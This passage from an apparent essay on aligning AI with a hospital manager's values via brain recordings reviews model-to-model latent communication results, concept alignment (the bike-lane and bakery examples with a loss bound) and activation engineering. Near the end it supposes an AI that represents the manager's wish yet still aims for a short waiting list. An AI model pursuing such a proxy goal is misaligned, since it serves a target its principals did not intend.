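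|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | 54.5% | 54.1% | 39.1% |
| Draft-KV | 55.4% | 38.2% | 39.1% |

Cache-to-Cache raised the receiver's score by 15 points, but almost none of the gain depended on what the sharer had sent. Draft-KV, which Wu and colleagues designed in response, gave a similar gain that disappeared when the receiver got the wrong message. A company selling coupling to hospitals should have to show that its gain also disappears when the AI gets another manager's recording.

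Other experiments give mixed results. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that exchanging internal states raised one model's score on mathematics problems by 15 points. The gain was still 8.3 points when the message concerned a different problem, so 6.7 points depended on the message being about the right one. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, gave two models one fact each and tested them on questions that required both. The model receiving the message was right 80.8% of the time with the correct message and 46.8% with a wrong one. This setup is closer to the hospital, where the manager knows things that the AI doesn't.

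Draft-KV also gives some support to the idea that words lose information. With a much larger sharer, the receiver answered 78.0% of general-knowledge questions correctly when given the sharer's internal states for a draft answer, and 72.1% when given the same draft as text. But Wu and colleagues trained the connection to help with multiple-choice questions, while the receiver got no such help with the text, so part of the difference may come from that training.

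The internal message that beat text carried states formed while the sharer was writing its draft, so it came from a model that had already put its answer into words. When a sharer sent only the states formed while reading the question, it made almost no difference whether the message was about the right question. Those states may have added little because both models had seen the question.

Matching two networks is much easier than matching a brain to a network. Researchers can record both networks completely and freeze them so that the translation stays correct. They can also measure how a small change in the translator affects the receiver's answer, and use that to improve the translator. Most language models learned from overlapping text, and their states can match closely enough that *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aligns one model's states with another's inputs using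 a directly calculated rotation instead of a trained translator.

Recordings capture only a small, noisy sample of a brain's activity, and that sample drifts over time. The AI also changes whenever its developer releases a new version. A hospital group with 1,000 managers and five AI models would need 5,000 separate maps, each of which would go out of date. Translating everything through one common space would reduce that to 1,005, one for each manager and each model. Shared structure between brains makes this plausible, but the common space would again work best for managers whose brains are typical.

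### Values expressed in the wrong concepts

Even a good match can mislead an AI that doesn't know how the manager sees the situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumed that the person understood bike lanes might conclude that they wanted to be hit by a bicycle.

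In another example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. An AI that assumes she knows about the door infers that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues therefore have the AI infer two things together from her behaviour, $\zeta$: her rewards, $R$, and her own simplified picture of how the world works, $\tilde{T}$. In symbols, it estimates

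$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T}).$$

They tested this on small mazes with shortcuts that some simulated walkers didn't recognise. One walker preferred the nearer goal but could reach it in only one maze out of three. The AI that inferred both things worked out the preference correctly, while the AI that inferred only rewards was confidently wrong. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to the first AI's.

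At the hospital, the manager never sends patients to a neighbouring hospital that has free beds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the manager dislikes transfers and, independently, a 50% chance that the manager doesn't know about the beds. If either is enough to prevent transfers, the probability of dislike is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

An AI that took the manager's knowledge for granted would put it at 100%.

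Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much such a mistake can cost. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $\Delta$ measures the largest gap between an action's real effects and the effects the person expects, then

$$\text{loss} \leq \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the limit is 9, and the highest possible total reward is 10. This is a worst case, and most misunderstandings will have a much smaller effect. But a small error about how someone sees the world can, in principle, produce a large error about what they want.

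A brain recording might show that the manager had never thought of the neighbouring hospital, but asking the manager would show that too, and the manager would also learn about the beds.

A related weakness of the map $W$ is that it always produces an output. When the pointers problem arises and the AI has no match for the manager's idea of a fair queue, $W$ will still translate the idea into some mixture of concepts the AI does have, and the result will look as precise as a correct translation.

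### Representing a want and having it

Even if the AI has the right concept and the translation is accurate, a close match with a person's brain could let the AI represent what the person wants without making the AI want it. In Zada and colleagues' conversations, the listener's brain activity came to resemble the speaker's in ways that a language model could predict. But if one patient said that he wanted to go home, the other could represent that wish accurately without wanting to go home.

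Writing to an AI's internal state can change its behaviour without giving it the manager's goal. The *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests inserting values learned from brain data through activation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs. Adding a pattern for "urgent patients first" might well make the AI favour urgent patients for a while. But a map from brain states to AI states that was trained on sentences would produce the state of an AI that had read about the manager's wish. An AI in that state could still aim for a short waiting list.

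Engineers could instead record $y$ while the AI pursued a goal, and pair it with the manager's brain activity while the manager held the same goal. The map might then produce a state that drives the AI's actions. But to collect these pairs, they would first need an AI that already pursued the manager's goals, and a way to tell that it did.
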